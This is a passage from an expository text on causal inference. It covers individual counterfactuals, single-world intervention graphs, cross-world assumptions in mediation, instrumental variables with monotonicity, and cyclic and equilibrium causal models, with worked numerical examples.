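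This equals the effect in the whole population only because smoking adds the same risk for both genotypes. In the earlier example, the doctors always prescribe the drug that matches a patient's type. Across all patients the two drugs do equally well, but of the patients who took drug 1, 10% stayed ill and 90% would have stayed ill on the other drug.

An investigator with both observational and experimental data can find the effect on the treated without knowing anyone's genotype. If nobody smokes, 33% of the population get cancer. Half the population would not have smoked anyway, and 21% of that half get cancer. For the overall rate to be 33%, the other half must have a 45% rate without smoking. A single experiment can also measure this effect directly. Yang and Bareinboim describe "counterfactual randomization", in which the experimenter first records what each person would have chosen and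 then assigns the treatment at random.

Questions about one person's two potential outcomes are harder. Suppose that in a randomised trial 50% of patients recover with a drug and 30% without it. A treated patient has recovered. What is the chance that she would have recovered untreated? The answer depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) go together in the same patient, and the trial shows only one of them for each. Three possibilities all fit the results:

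- If the drug never harms anyone, the 30% who recover without it also recover with it, and the chance is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.
- If the two outcomes are independent, the chance is 30%.
- If everybody who recovers without the drug would stay ill on it, the chance is zero.

Pearl calls the complement, P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), the probability of necessity. Imbens notes that lawyers routinely ask such "but-for" questions, while economists focus on the effects of interventions.

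### Pearl's three steps

Given a complete structural causal model, counterfactuals become a matter of calculation. Pearl's method has three steps:

1. Update the distribution of the error terms to fit what actually happened.
2. Intervene by replacing the equation for the variable in question.
3. Predict the outcome from the changed model, using the updated errors.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives an example of an individual counterfactual. A randomised trial assigns doses T between 0 and 10 and measures a health score Y. At each dose, scores are normally distributed with mean m(T) = 10 sin(πT/14) and standard deviation 1, so the mean is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. The counterfactual question is what she would have scored on dose 6.

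Suppose first that Y = m(T) + U, where the error U is independent of the dose. Alice's error must be 5 − 7.8 = −2.8. Setting T to 6 and keeping her error gives 9.7 − 2.8 = 6.9.

Suppose that above dose 5 the error is subtracted instead of added, so that Y = m(T) − U. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, every dose still produces the same distribution of scores, and no trial could distinguish this model from the first. Alice's error is still −2.8, but her score on dose 6 would have been 9.7 + 2.8 ≈ 12.6. When the dose changes from 4 to 6, patients keep their rank in the first model, while the ranking reverses in the second. De Lara adds a third model, in which a patient's scores at the two doses have a correlation of 0.61. It predicts a score of about 8.0 for Alice, give or take 0.8.

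The first step doesn't always determine the error terms completely. For example, 80% of smokers with tar carry the genotype. Learning that one of them has cancer raises the probability that this smoker carries it to 89%, so the prediction must average over both genotypes.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that disagreements like the one about Alice arise for almost all models. The disagreement does not affect the choice of dose for the next patient, which depends only on the distributions that the trial reveals. In 2000, Dawid called counterfactuals about individuals "metaphysical" and advised researchers to stay with interventions. De Lara agrees that nobody can test them but argues that concepts such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on them. He therefore proposes writing a model in two parts. One gives the distribution of outcomes at each dose, which an experiment can check,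 and the other explicitly states how a person's outcomes at different doses are assumed to be related.

### Splitting a node

Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced **single-world intervention graphs** in 2013 to put potential outcomes on a causal graph. To draw one for an intervention on smoking, split X into two halves. The random half, X, keeps the incoming arrows and stands for what a person would choose. The fixed half, x, keeps the outgoing arrows and stands for the value that somebody assigns. Then relabel every descendant of x as a potential outcome:

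$$U \rightarrow X \qquad\qquad x \rightarrow M(x) \rightarrow Y(x) \leftarrow U$$

The rules of d-separation still apply, except that an open path may not pass through a fixed half. The only path between X and Y(x) is X ← U → Y(x), and conditioning on the genotype blocks it. So Y(x) is independent of X given U, which is the ignorability assumption behind the adjustment formula. The same independence gives

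$$P(X{=}x', U{=}u, Y(x){=}y) = P(u)\,P(x' \mid u)\,P(y \mid x, u)$$

and this formula, with x′ = 1 and x = 0, produced the 0.45 for smokers who had not smoked.

These graphs can reveal independences that are hard to see otherwise. In his 2009 textbook, Pearl claims that a certain graph does not imply a particular independence between a treatment and a potential outcome. Wang and colleagues correct this by splitting the two treatments in the graph, which lets them read the independence directly from the result.

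Y(0) and Y(1) never appear on the same graph, which is why these graphs are called "single-world". The graph implies that each is independent of X given U, but it implies nothing about the two together.

### What independent errors add

Pearl's independent-errors model makes assumptions about several worlds at once, and Wang and colleagues count them for three yes-or-no variables. Let L be a person's education, A whether they enrol in job training and Y whether they find work, with the arrows L → A, L → Y and A → Y. Describing a person completely takes seven yes-or-no answers: their education, whether they would enrol at each of the two levels of education, and whether they would find work under each of the four combinations of education and training. These answers have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

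| Assumption | Free parameters | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 128 − 1 |
| No unmeasured confounding: A is independent of Y(0), and of Y(1), given L | 123 | One equation for each of 2 outcomes at 2 levels of education |
| A is independent of the pair Y(0), Y(1), given L | 121 | Three equations at each of 2 levels of education |
| Independent errors | 19 | 1 for L, 3 for the two enrolment answers, 15 for the four employment answers |

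The second line is enough to identify the average effect of training. Assuming independent errors adds another 104 constraints that aren't needed to identify it. Most of these are **cross-world assumptions**, which relate what a person would do in one situation to what would happen to them in another. For example, whether somebody would enrol if they had a good education must be independent of whether they would find work if they had a poor education.

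To check that directly, an experimenter would have to give the same person both a good and a poor education. Wang and colleagues therefore object that such assumptions cannot be tested even when researchers can randomise every treatment. They add that statisticians new to the field often take independent errors for a mild technical condition, like the similar-sounding one in regression, but regard "no unmeasured confounding" as a very strong assumption. The table shows that assuming independent errors is much stronger than assuming no unmeasured confounding.

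### Natural direct effects

In return, the extra constraints identify some quantities that weaker models cannot. Suppose smoking causes cancer both through tar and directly. How much would it raise the cancer rate if everybody's tar stayed as it would have been without smoking? This is the **natural direct effect**:

$$E[\,Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0)\,]$$

Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a person who smokes but has the tar of their non-smoking self. If nothing confounds the treatment and the errors are independent, the mediation formula gives its average:

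$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid X{=}1, M{=}m]\; P(M{=}m \mid X{=}0)$$

In the version of the smoking example where smoking directly adds 0.1 to the probability of cancer, we can apply the formula within each genotype and average the results. That gives 0.43, compared with 0.33 if nobody smokes. So 0.10 of the total effect of 0.34 is direct.

The formula requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0), although the first belongs to a world with smoking and the second to a world without. This independence fails in a simple model made of coin tosses. Each person has a hidden coin toss V. Without treatment, M equals V and Y is a separate toss. With treatment, M is a separate toss, and Y is 1 exactly when M matches V.

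Whatever an experimenter does to X, to M or to both, the remaining variables behave like independent fair coins, as if no variable affected another. The mediation formula therefore gives a natural direct effect of zero. But M(0) is V, so giving a treated person the mediator value they would have had if untreated always produces a match with V, and Y(1, M(0)) is always 1. Since Y(0) averages 0.5, the true natural direct effect is 0.5. The hidden coin affects the mediator only in the untreated and the outcome only in the treated, so it doesn't confound the two in any single world. A single-world graph permits such a coin, but the assumption of independent errors rules it out.

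*The Causal Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) presents independent errors as a familiar requirement. The standard method in psychology, which Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986, regresses the outcome on the treatment with and without the mediator, and attributes the change in the treatment's coefficient to the mediator. That method already requires uncorrelated errors, which randomising the treatment does not guarantee, since something may still affect both the mediator and the outcome. It also requires linear equations. Pearl's formula drops the linearity requirement but still requires independent errors.

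This defence is only partly successful. In a linear model, a person's errors play the same role with and without treatment, so an independence that holds in one world also holds in the other. This no longer follows when the equations can take any form, so the assumption is stronger than it was for Baron and Kenny. Still, the coin model does contain a factor that affects both the mediator and the outcome. A researcher who has looked hard for such factors has some reason to trust the formula, even though no ordinary experiment would reveal a mistake.

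Yang and Bareinboim narrow the disagreement by separating the cross-world assumptions that an experiment could in principle test from those it could not. The natural direct effect needs only assumptions about different variables in different worlds, such as M(0) and Y(1, m). These are testable if an experimenter can send one value of the treatment to the mediator and another to the outcome. In the coin model, such an experiment would make every outcome 1 and expose the hidden coin. For smoking, the experiment would require something like a cigarette that lacks only the tar. Assumptions about one variable in two worlds, such as M(0) together with M(1), are untestable. The natural direct effect does not need them, so Yang and Bareinboim recommend a model that leaves them out.

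### Instrumental variables and defiers

Some assumptions concern the shape of a function, and an ordinary arrow doesn't record them. The best-known case comes from instrumental variables. Plecko, Maiti and Bareinboim, in *Potential Outcomes vs. Graphical Causality*, use the example of an invitation to a job-training programme (Z), which affects participation (X), which may lead to a promotion (Y). Hidden factors such as ambition affect both participation and promotion, so the graph is Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y. Suppose the employer sends the invitations at random, with these hypothetical results:

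| | Took part, promoted | Took part, not promoted | Stayed out, promoted | Stayed out, not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 34% | 26% | 8% | 32% |
| Not invited | 14% | 6% | 20% | 60% |

The graph alone gives only bounds on the average effect of training. If everybody trained, at least 34% would be promoted, because that many of the invited trained and were promoted. At most 74% would be promoted, because 26% of the invited trained and were not promoted. If nobody trained, the same reasoning applied to the second row gives a figure between 20% and 40%. The effect is therefore between −6 and +54 percentage points, and these data allow no narrower range.

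Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 how to get a definite answer to a different question. They divided people into four types:

- **Compliers** take part if invited and not otherwise.
- **Always-takers** take part either way.
- **Never-takers** stay out either way.
- **Defiers** take part only if they are not invited.

If there are no defiers, the invitation can only push people towards taking part, which is an example of **monotonicity**. Anybody who takes part uninvited is then an always-taker, so always-takers make up 20% of the population. The 60% who take part when invited are always-takers and compliers, so compliers make up 60% − 20% = 40% of the population.

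The same subtraction works for promotions. People who trained and were promoted make up 34% of the invited and 14% of the uninvited, and the difference of 20% consists of compliers who get promoted with training. That is half of all compliers. For promotions without training, the difference is 20% − 8% = 12%, or three in ten compliers. Training therefore raises a complier's chance of promotion from 0.3 to 0.5. The usual formula reaches the same figure in one step:

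$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z{=}1] - E[Y \mid Z{=}0]}{E[X \mid Z{=}1] - E[X \mid Z{=}0]} = \frac{0.42 - 0.34}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.2$$

This can be wrong if there are defiers. Exactly the same table could also come from a population in which 50% are compliers, whose chance of promotion is 0.5 with training and 0.4 without it, 10% are defiers (0.5 with, 0.8 without), 10% are always-takers (0.9 with) and 30% are never-takers (0 without). The effect among compliers would be 0.1.

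"No defiers" compares what one person would do with and without an invitation, so it is a cross-world assumption too. A negative number from any of the subtractions would refute it, but the example with defiers produces none. The assumption also doesn't narrow the range for the whole population, because the data never show what would happen to always-takers without training or to never-takers with it.

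### Can a graph carry such an assumption?

The arrow Z → X means only that an invitation may affect participation. In his 2020 essay, Imbens gives this limitation as one reason why economists prefer potential outcomes, which make it easy to state monotonicity and other shape restrictions such as convexity. He had already argued this with Pearl and his collaborators Bryant Chen and Elias Bareinboim in the comments on *Are economists smarter than epidemiologists?* (2014), a blog post by eb. Imbens asked how anyone could tell from the graph that the effect among compliers is identifiable.

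Pearl conceded that the graph alone could not show it. Chen and Bareinboim described how researchers first find out what the graph identifies without further assumptions, then add monotonicity or linearity by algebra. They also pointed out that the structural equations already contain the four types, as values of the hidden error term.

They also argued that graphs help earlier, when researchers decide whether a variable is a valid instrument. Suppose the instrument is how close a worker lives to a training centre at the workplace. Living nearby may also lead to longer hours at the office, and so to higher pay. Adjusting for hours solves this problem in a linear model, unless unmeasured efficiency affects both hours and pay. In that case hours are a collider, and proximity is not a valid instrument with or without the adjustment.

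One reply to Imbens's objection is to put signs on the arrows. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, sets out the rules. An arrow from A to Y gets a plus sign if, whatever the values of Y's other parents, raising A shifts the distribution of Y upwards or leaves it alone. It gets a minus sign if raising A shifts the distribution downwards or leaves it alone, again whatever the other parents' values. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, and a path with any unsigned arrow has no sign. In the smoking graph, both arrows out of the genotype are positive, so the back-door path is positive and the observed association overstates the effect of smoking.

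*Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) shows that signs can sometimes establish that an effect exists even without data on the confounders. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to get a drug and less likely to recover, and that severity is the only confounder. The back-door path is negative, so if the drug did nothing, treated patients would recover no more often than untreated ones. If they do recover more often, the drug must have an effect. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) also uses monotonicity to construct a test for hidden confounding of a mediator, using the example of high cholesterol as a mediator between smoking and heart disease.

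A sign of this kind does not exclude defiers. The invitation raises participation from 20% to 60% in both versions of the training example, so the arrow Z → X gets a plus sign in both. In *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints*, Maiti, Plecko and Bareinboim use a stricter sign, which means that the cause never moves any individual in the direction opposite to the sign. They turn the subtraction from the training example into a general rule and build it into an algorithm. The algorithm takes a graph with signs, a counterfactual question and a list of the available data, and returns either a formula or a report of failure.

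Their main example concerns 401(k) plans, which are American retirement savings accounts. The question is how enrolling affects total wealth among people who enrol if and only if they are eligible. Eligibility looks like an instrument for enrolment, but in their graph occupation may affect both eligibility and wealth, so the usual formula fails. A taste for saving may also affect both enrolment and financial assets. The effect is still identifiable, in two parts:

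- Eligibility is a valid instrument for the effect of enrolment on financial assets, because the hidden link with wealth doesn't interfere there.
- Adjusting for eligibility and income gives the joint effect of enrolment and financial assets on wealth.

Maiti and colleagues tested the resulting formula on 30,000 artificial cases from a model they had fitted to real data. The formula recovered the true effects, while the usual one did not. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real savers, because the artificial data were generated to satisfy the assumptions.

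Maiti and colleagues prove that every formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that no formula exists when the step that applies the signs fails. The rules cover variables with two values, or questions that can be reduced to two values, such as whether income exceeds some threshold. They do not yet cover convexity or concavity.

Imbens was right that an ordinary arrow leaves out monotonicity, but a graph with signs can include it, and the algorithm can use it even in problems that the standard formulas of econometrics do not cover. The researcher still has to justify each plus sign by explaining why nobody would defy the invitation, and the four types may well be more helpful than the graph for explaining this.

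### Additive noise

Another common assumption is that each error is added to a function of the causes, as in Y = f(X) + U. De Lara points out that this determines all the counterfactuals, because everybody keeps their error and therefore their rank. The first model for Alice had this form. Researchers often choose it for convenience, without intending to make any claim about what would have happened to individuals.

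Additive noise can also reveal the direction of an arrow. Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = X + U. When Y is 0, X is 0, and when Y is 2, X is 1, but when Y is 1, X could be either. If the arrow ran from Y to X with additive noise, X would be equally uncertain at every value of Y. Only X → Y fits, although the two directions are Markov equivalent.

Wang and colleagues review the general results. The direction is identifiable if the equations are linear and the errors are not normally distributed, or if the errors are normal and the function is not linear. If the equations are linear and the errors are normal, the direction is not identifiable unless all the errors have the same variance, which depends on the units used to measure the variables.

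The additive-noise assumption can also fail for a process as a whole even when it holds for each step. If Y = X + U and Z = Y² plus another error, then Z varies more when X is large, so the noise in the relation between X and Z is not additive. Since most arrows stand for a chain of unrecorded steps, Wang and colleagues suggest treating additive noise as an approximation.

### Arrows that exist only in some contexts

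An arrow belongs in the graph if the cause matters for anyone under any circumstances. In the 2014 exchange, Imbens raised the example of Angrist's use of the Vietnam-era draft lottery as an instrument for the effect of military service on earnings. Imbens found it plausible that the lottery number had no effect of its own on the earnings of men who would have served anyway, or who could not serve for medical reasons. But some men with a bad number stayed in college or went to Canada to avoid the draft, and that could have changed their earnings. He had seen no natural way to draw an arrow that exists for only some types of people. Pearl answered that going to Canada and earning less is itself a path in a causal graph. That is true, but the graph then includes that path for everybody.

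**Context-specific independence** is the general term for a dependence that disappears at particular values of another variable. It can determine whether an effect is identifiable. Suppose patients arrive at one of two hospitals by chance. Doctors at the first choose between two drugs based on how ill the patient seems, which nobody records. The second hospital assigns the drugs by date of birth. The graph needs an arrow from illness to drug because of the first hospital, and that arrow makes the drug's effect on recovery unidentifiable from the graph alone. But someone who knows how the second hospital assigns drugs can estimate the effect by comparing patients there who received different drugs.

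Interventions themselves have this structure, since the genotype has no influence on smoking once someone sets X. Dawid's graphs keep the arrow from genotype to smoking whether or not someone sets X.

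## Feedback, equilibrium and continuous time

Anxiety keeps people awake, and lack of sleep makes them more anxious. A DAG can include an arrow for either effect but not both, because the two arrows would form a cycle. Without cycles, we can solve the structural equations one at a time, causes before effects, so they always have exactly one solution. The factorisation of the joint distribution and the theorem behind d-separation also depend on the absence of cycles.

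But feedback is common. A thermostat responds to the temperature it controls, and predators and prey limit each other's numbers. Gorbach and colleagues quote a 2005 study that used an acyclic method to map signalling networks in cells, although such networks "are known to be rich in feedback loops".

### One node for each moment

The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate node at each time step. If anxiety on Monday affects sleep on Tuesday, which affects anxiety on Wednesday, the graph has three nodes in a row and no loop. All the methods for DAGs then apply.

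This only works if the measurements are frequent enough to capture the process. Suppose anxiety and insomnia each respond to the other's value on the previous day, with a coefficient of 0.5 and new independent errors every day, and a researcher records both on odd-numbered days. Anxiety on day 3 depends on insomnia on day 2, which depends on anxiety on day 1. Anxiety on odd days is therefore linked to insomnia only on even days, which the researcher didn't record. Once the starting values no longer matter, the two recorded series are independent. The researcher would conclude that neither variable affects the other, even though holding anxiety one unit higher would raise insomnia by 0.5.

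Using separate time steps also doesn't help when each person is measured only once, after the process has settled. The data then contain no time order, so the model has to include the loop itself.

### Two variables in a loop

Let X be a person's anxiety and Y their insomnia, both measured from the average:

$$X = aY + e_1, \qquad Y = bX + e_2$$

The errors stand for lasting influences, such as a stressful job (e₁) or a noisy street (e₂). They are independent and have variance 1. If ab is not 1, the equations have one solution:

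$$X = \frac{e_1 + a e_2}{1 - ab}, \qquad Y = \frac{b e_1 + e_2}{1 - ab}$$

If a = b = 0.5, setting X to x replaces the first equation and leaves Y = 0.5x + e₂, so the effect of anxiety on insomnia is 0.5. The intervention removes the return arrow, so the arrow doesn't change this effect.

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of (a + b)/(1 + a²) = 0.8. The slope is too large because people on noisy streets sleep badly and become anxious as a result, so X is correlated with e₂. This bias comes from the return arrow, not from a confounder that could be adjusted for. If the errors are normal, the data also fit a model with only the arrow X → Y or only the arrow Y → X, with an effect of 0.8 in either case.

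Pushing a variable, unlike holding it fixed, leaves the loop operating. If a more stressful job adds 1 to e₁, anxiety rises by 1/0.75 = 1.33 and insomnia by 0.67. The ratio of the two changes is 0.5, which is the correct effect. An instrument that affects insomnia only through anxiety can therefore be used to recover b from observational data. Ni describes a 2025 result by Sarkar and colleagues that extends this idea to larger linear systems with hidden common causes. Under some further conditions, all the coefficients are identifiable if each variable has its own instrument.

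As Ni points out, a model of feedback must also specify how the errors behave over time. Here each person's errors stay fixed while anxiety and insomnia settle, and their correlation ends up at 0.8. In the daily example, the coefficients were the same but the errors were new each day, and anxiety and insomnia were uncorrelated on any given day.

### When the equations have no solution, or one that nobody reaches

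If a = 2 and b = 0.5, then ab = 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = X + e₁ + 2e₂, which is impossible unless e₁ + 2e₂ = 0. With continuous errors this has probability zero, so in general the model has no solution.

If a = 2 and b = 1, the equations have a strange solution. For a person with e₁ = e₂ = 1, it is X = −3 and Y = −2, so a stressful job and a noisy street would leave that person calmer and better rested than average. If the person starts at X = Y = 0 and each variable repeatedly adjusts to the other's last value, (X, Y) goes through (1, 1), (3, 2), (5, 4) and (9, 6) and keeps growing, never reaching the solution.

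Ni shows that repeated adjustment reaches the solution from every starting point only if ab lies between −1 and 1. If the variables adjust continuously instead of in steps, ab only needs to be below 1. With strong negative feedback, such as a = 2 and b = −1, the variables therefore reach the solution in continuous time but not in steps.

*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) gives a similar example of a power grid. Repeated adjustment diverges when the coupling is strong, but the equations still have a well-defined equilibrium, and the paper uses that equilibrium to calculate the effects of interventions. This is reasonable only if the real grid has some other way of reaching it.

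*Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of cyclic models. An early version, *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (2018), gives simple examples of what can go wrong. In one, the equations are X = Y − Y² + e² and Y = X. Together they imply Y² = e², so Y = e and Y = −e are both solutions, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

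An intervention can also destroy a solution. Consider three variables:

$$X_1 = X_2 + e_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + e_2, \qquad X_3 = -X_1 + e_3$$

X₁ and X₂ reinforce each other, while X₃ falls when X₁ rises and so pulls X₂ down. The equations have one solution, with X₁ = e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If X₃ is set to 1, the first two equations require e₁ + e₂ + 1 = 0, which has probability zero. If the variables adjust continuously, the original system settles, but with X₃ fixed at 1, X₁ and X₂ drift together indefinitely. Setting X₂ as well restores a solution, since X₁ is then X₂ + e₁.

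To allow for such cases, Bongers and colleagues define a model by its equations and error distribution, without requiring the equations to have a solution. An intervention then always produces another model, though that model may not have a solution.

The best-behaved cyclic models are called **simple**. In these models, the equations for any subset of the variables have exactly one solution, whatever the values of the remaining variables and (with probability one) the errors. The loop between anxiety and insomnia is simple whenever ab is not 1. The model with the brake is not simple, because the equations for X₁ and X₂ alone have no solution. According to *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), simple models keep many of the attractive properties of acyclic ones, including a unique distribution and arrows with an intuitive causal meaning. Every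 intervention on a simple model gives another simple model.

### Sigma-separation

Even when a cyclic model has a unique solution, d-separation can give the wrong answer. Suppose that people differ in how strongly insomnia affects their anxiety, A, and how strongly anxiety affects their insomnia, B:

$$X = AY + e_1, \qquad Y = BX + e_2$$

A and B are independent, and each is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The graph is A → X ⇄ Y ← B. Under d-separation, conditioning on X and Y blocks every path between A and B. For instance, conditioning on X blocks the path A → X → Y ← B because X is the middle of a chain. So A and B should be independent among people with the same levels of anxiety and insomnia.

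A and B are not independent among people whose anxiety and insomnia are both very close to average. Half of those with A = 0 have B = 0.8, compared with only 26% of those with A = 0.8. When both influences are strong, the loop multiplies every disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, so these people are spread widely and few of them are near the average.

This problem does not arise when everyone has the same coefficients, because the loop then magnifies everyone's disturbances equally. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) lists the cyclic models for which d-separation is known to hold. They include linear models with continuous errors, and models with discrete variables in which the equations for any set of variables and all their ancestors have a unique solution.

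For other models, Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij introduced **sigma-separation** in 2017. It treats colliders as d-separation does but changes the rule for chains and forks. Two variables belong to the same loop if each can be reached from the other by following the arrows. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if that variable has an arrow on the path to a variable outside its loop.

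In the example, X points to Y, which is in the same loop, so conditioning on X no longer blocks the path. Y is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path. Sigma-separation therefore doesn't imply that A and B are independent. If insomnia (Y) also causes accidents (W), however, conditioning on Y does block the path X → Y → W, because W is outside the loop. Among people with equal insomnia, knowing their anxiety (X) doesn't help predict accidents.

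D-separation and sigma-separation agree in an acyclic graph because no two variables share a loop. In a cyclic graph, sigma-separation implies fewer independences, and these hold whenever the equations for each loop have a unique solution given the variables outside it. In a simple model they also hold after any intervention, but one has to identify the loops again because setting a variable can break a loop.

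### A do-calculus for cyclic graphs

*Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (Forré and Mooij, 2019) extends the do-calculus, back-door adjustment and the ID algorithm to graphs with loops. Its proof of the do-calculus rules adds intervention variables to the graph, as the proof for DAGs does, but then applies sigma-separation instead of d-separation.

In the graph X ⇄ Y → W, for example, replacing do(y) with y in P(w | do(y)) requires W to be independent of the intervention variable F_Y given Y. Every path from F_Y to W leaves the loop through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks it. Regressing accidents on insomnia therefore gives the correct effect, even though insomnia is part of a loop. The same step fails for the effect of X on Y because X is a collider on the path F_X → X ← Y. Conditioning on X opens that path, which is consistent with the biased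 slope of 0.8.

A loop among covariates is often harmless. In an example from Gorbach and colleagues, two covariates influence each other and both affect the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for both gives the correct effect. A researcher using potential outcomes needs to assume only ignorability given the two covariates and can disregard the loop. A researcher using graphs can apply the extended back-door criterion or merge the two covariates into one node.

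The extended rules require the equations for every loop to have compatible solutions under every intervention. The model with the brake doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do many physical systems.

### Choosing among several solutions

If two variables A and B can each be 0 or 1 and each copies the other, both could be 0 or both could be 1, and the equations give no probability for either outcome. In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) propose a rule for assigning these probabilities. They cut the loop by letting B copy a fair coin instead of A, then keep only the cases in which A matches the coin, as it would have to if the loop were closed. Each outcome then has probability 1/2. If a model has a unique solution, the rule gives the usual distribution.

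The method comes from quantum teleportation and works for every model whose variables have finitely many values, provided a solution exists. Ferradini and colleagues also define a new graphical test for these models, p-separation. It is sound and complete, meaning it identifies exactly the independences that hold in every such model with the given graph. They describe a graph for which d-separation and sigma-separation disagree, but only models with continuous variables can violate the independences that d-separation implies.

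The rule weights all solutions for the same error values equally. This is a convention, and a real system might reach one solution far more often than another.

Dadgostari and Nazemi make the choice of solution part of the model. In their equilibrium games, the structural equations describe how each player responds to the others, and a selection rule picks the equilibrium. An intervention can set one player's action, but it can also change the payoffs, remove a player or replace the selection rule. The modeler then solves the changed game.

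Suppose two firms each choose to produce 6 units minus half of the other's output, so each produces 4. A tax that cuts the first firm's chosen output by 1.5 units for any given rival output would lower its output from 4 to 2, because the rival would expand to 5. Setting the first firm's output directly to 2 would also make the rival produce 5, but the first firm would no longer respond to the rival.

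### Equilibria that structural equations cannot describe

In a physical system, the starting point often decides which equilibrium the system reaches. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, show that this can make a complete structural causal model of the equilibria impossible. Their example is a basic chemical reaction. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or releases a product P and the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. With the reaction rates from their simulation, the concentrations change as follows:

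$$\dot S = 0.4 - SE + 0.3C, \qquad \dot E = -SE + 1.4C$$
$$\dot C = SE - 1.4C, \qquad \dot P = 1.1C - 0.5P$$

The dot stands for the rate of change. The enzyme only moves between its free and bound forms, so the total E + C stays at its starting value. If that total is 1, the system settles at C = 0.36, E = 0.64 and S = 0.8. If the total is 2, C still settles at 0.36, but E settles at 1.64 and S at 0.31.

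To find the structural equation for a variable, hold the other three fixed and see where it settles. This gives

$$S = \frac{0.4 + 0.3C}{E}, \qquad E = \frac{1.4C}{S}, \qquad C = \frac{SE}{1.4}, \qquad P = 2.2C$$

The second and third equations are the same relation rearranged, and none of the four includes the total amount of enzyme. Both equilibria satisfy all four equations, as do infinitely many others, so the model cannot predict where an undisturbed system will settle.

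Using E = total − C as the equation for E would solve that problem, but it can give the wrong equilibrium when an intervention fixes C. Suppose the total is 1 and an intervention holds S at 1 and C at 0.5. The equation gives E = 0.5, but the free enzyme settles at 0.7, because holding C fixed means adding or removing complex from outside, so the total is no longer constant. No structural causal model with these four variables gives the right equilibrium under every intervention.

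Blom and colleagues therefore propose **causal constraints models**, which list the interventions under which each constraint still holds. The conservation of enzyme, for example, holds unless somebody sets E or C. In a structural causal model, each equation belongs to one variable and stops holding only when somebody intervenes on that variable. Blom and colleagues prove that their models can represent all the equilibria of a dynamical system under every intervention that holds variables constant.

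Causal constraints models can also represent systems that don't settle. Holding C at any value other than 0.36 stops substrate from leaving as fast as it arrives, so S and E can't both reach an equilibrium. In the standard predator-prey equations, the two populations cycle endlessly unless they start at a balance point. A structural causal model built from those equations gives the balance point as a solution, even though the cycling populations never approach it. A causal constraints model can include the quantity that stays constant during the cycles, and then it correctly has no solution.

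The result concerns summaries of the final state. The differential equations themselves represent the reaction without difficulty. Blom and colleagues also show that an ordinary structural causal model works for S, E and P if nobody can intervene on C. Their alternative, however, does not yet have graphs that can be read like a DAG.

### The ideal gas law

For a gas in a sealed, rigid container, pressure is proportional to temperature. Blom and colleagues point out that a structural causal model must include this law twice, once as the equation for pressure and once as the equation for temperature. Setting both variables removes both equations, so the model then allows combinations that the law forbids. In a causal constraints model, the law appears once and holds under every intervention. If pressure and temperature are set to incompatible values, the model has no solution, which is correct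 because that combination is physically impossible.

The effect of do(T = 600) on a gas also depends on whether its pressure or its volume is free to change. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles its pressure in a rigid container, but doubles its volume if a piston keeps the pressure constant.

Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, calls such a law a "causal zero" and stores it in the graph without arrows. An intervention must specify both the variable being set and the variable that responds. The law then becomes an ordinary equation for the responding variable, with arrows into it from the other variables in the law. If these arrows don't create a loop, the standard do-calculus applies. A causal constraints model checks whether an intervention is compatible with the law, whereas Kalinin's method also produces the equation for the responding variable.

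The idea of assigning each equilibrium equation to a variable is older, and Kalinin credits it to Mooij, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf. He also discusses Pearl's view that equilibrium constraints need no new device, because one can describe the system at a deeper level. For the gas, one would model how heat speeds up the molecules, how they strike the piston, and how the piston moves when the forces on its two sides differ. Each of these steps has a direction. But a researcher with only equilibrium measurements may not be able to estimate such a model, and Kalinin's notation at least shows what the researcher must know about the container.

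### Graphs in continuous time

Kalinin regards a loop in a physical system as a sign that somebody has left out time. No influence travels instantly, so a sufficiently detailed description has no loops. He therefore starts from what he calls causal differential equations. For anxiety and insomnia, they could be

$$\dot X = aY - X + e_1, \qquad \dot Y = bX - Y + e_2$$

A graph for such equations has an arrow from X to Y if X appears in the equation for the rate of change of Y. Arrows in both directions cause no difficulty, because the current values determine the rates, and the rates determine the values a moment later. An intervention on X sets it to x and replaces its equation with $\dot X = 0$, so that it stays there. Y then moves towards bx + e₂, the value that the equilibrium model gives for the same intervention.

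The differential equations also show how long an effect takes. With b = 0.5, raising X by one unit and holding it there raises Y by 0.32 after one unit of time, 0.43 after two and 0.5 at equilibrium. The equilibrium model gives only the last figure. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* describes structural causal models as compressed representations of a process in time and shows how to derive them from stable processes in discrete and continuous time.

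We cannot recover the full dynamics from the equilibrium. If insomnia responded twice as fast, the equilibrium would be the same, so equilibrium data contain no information about how fast it responds.

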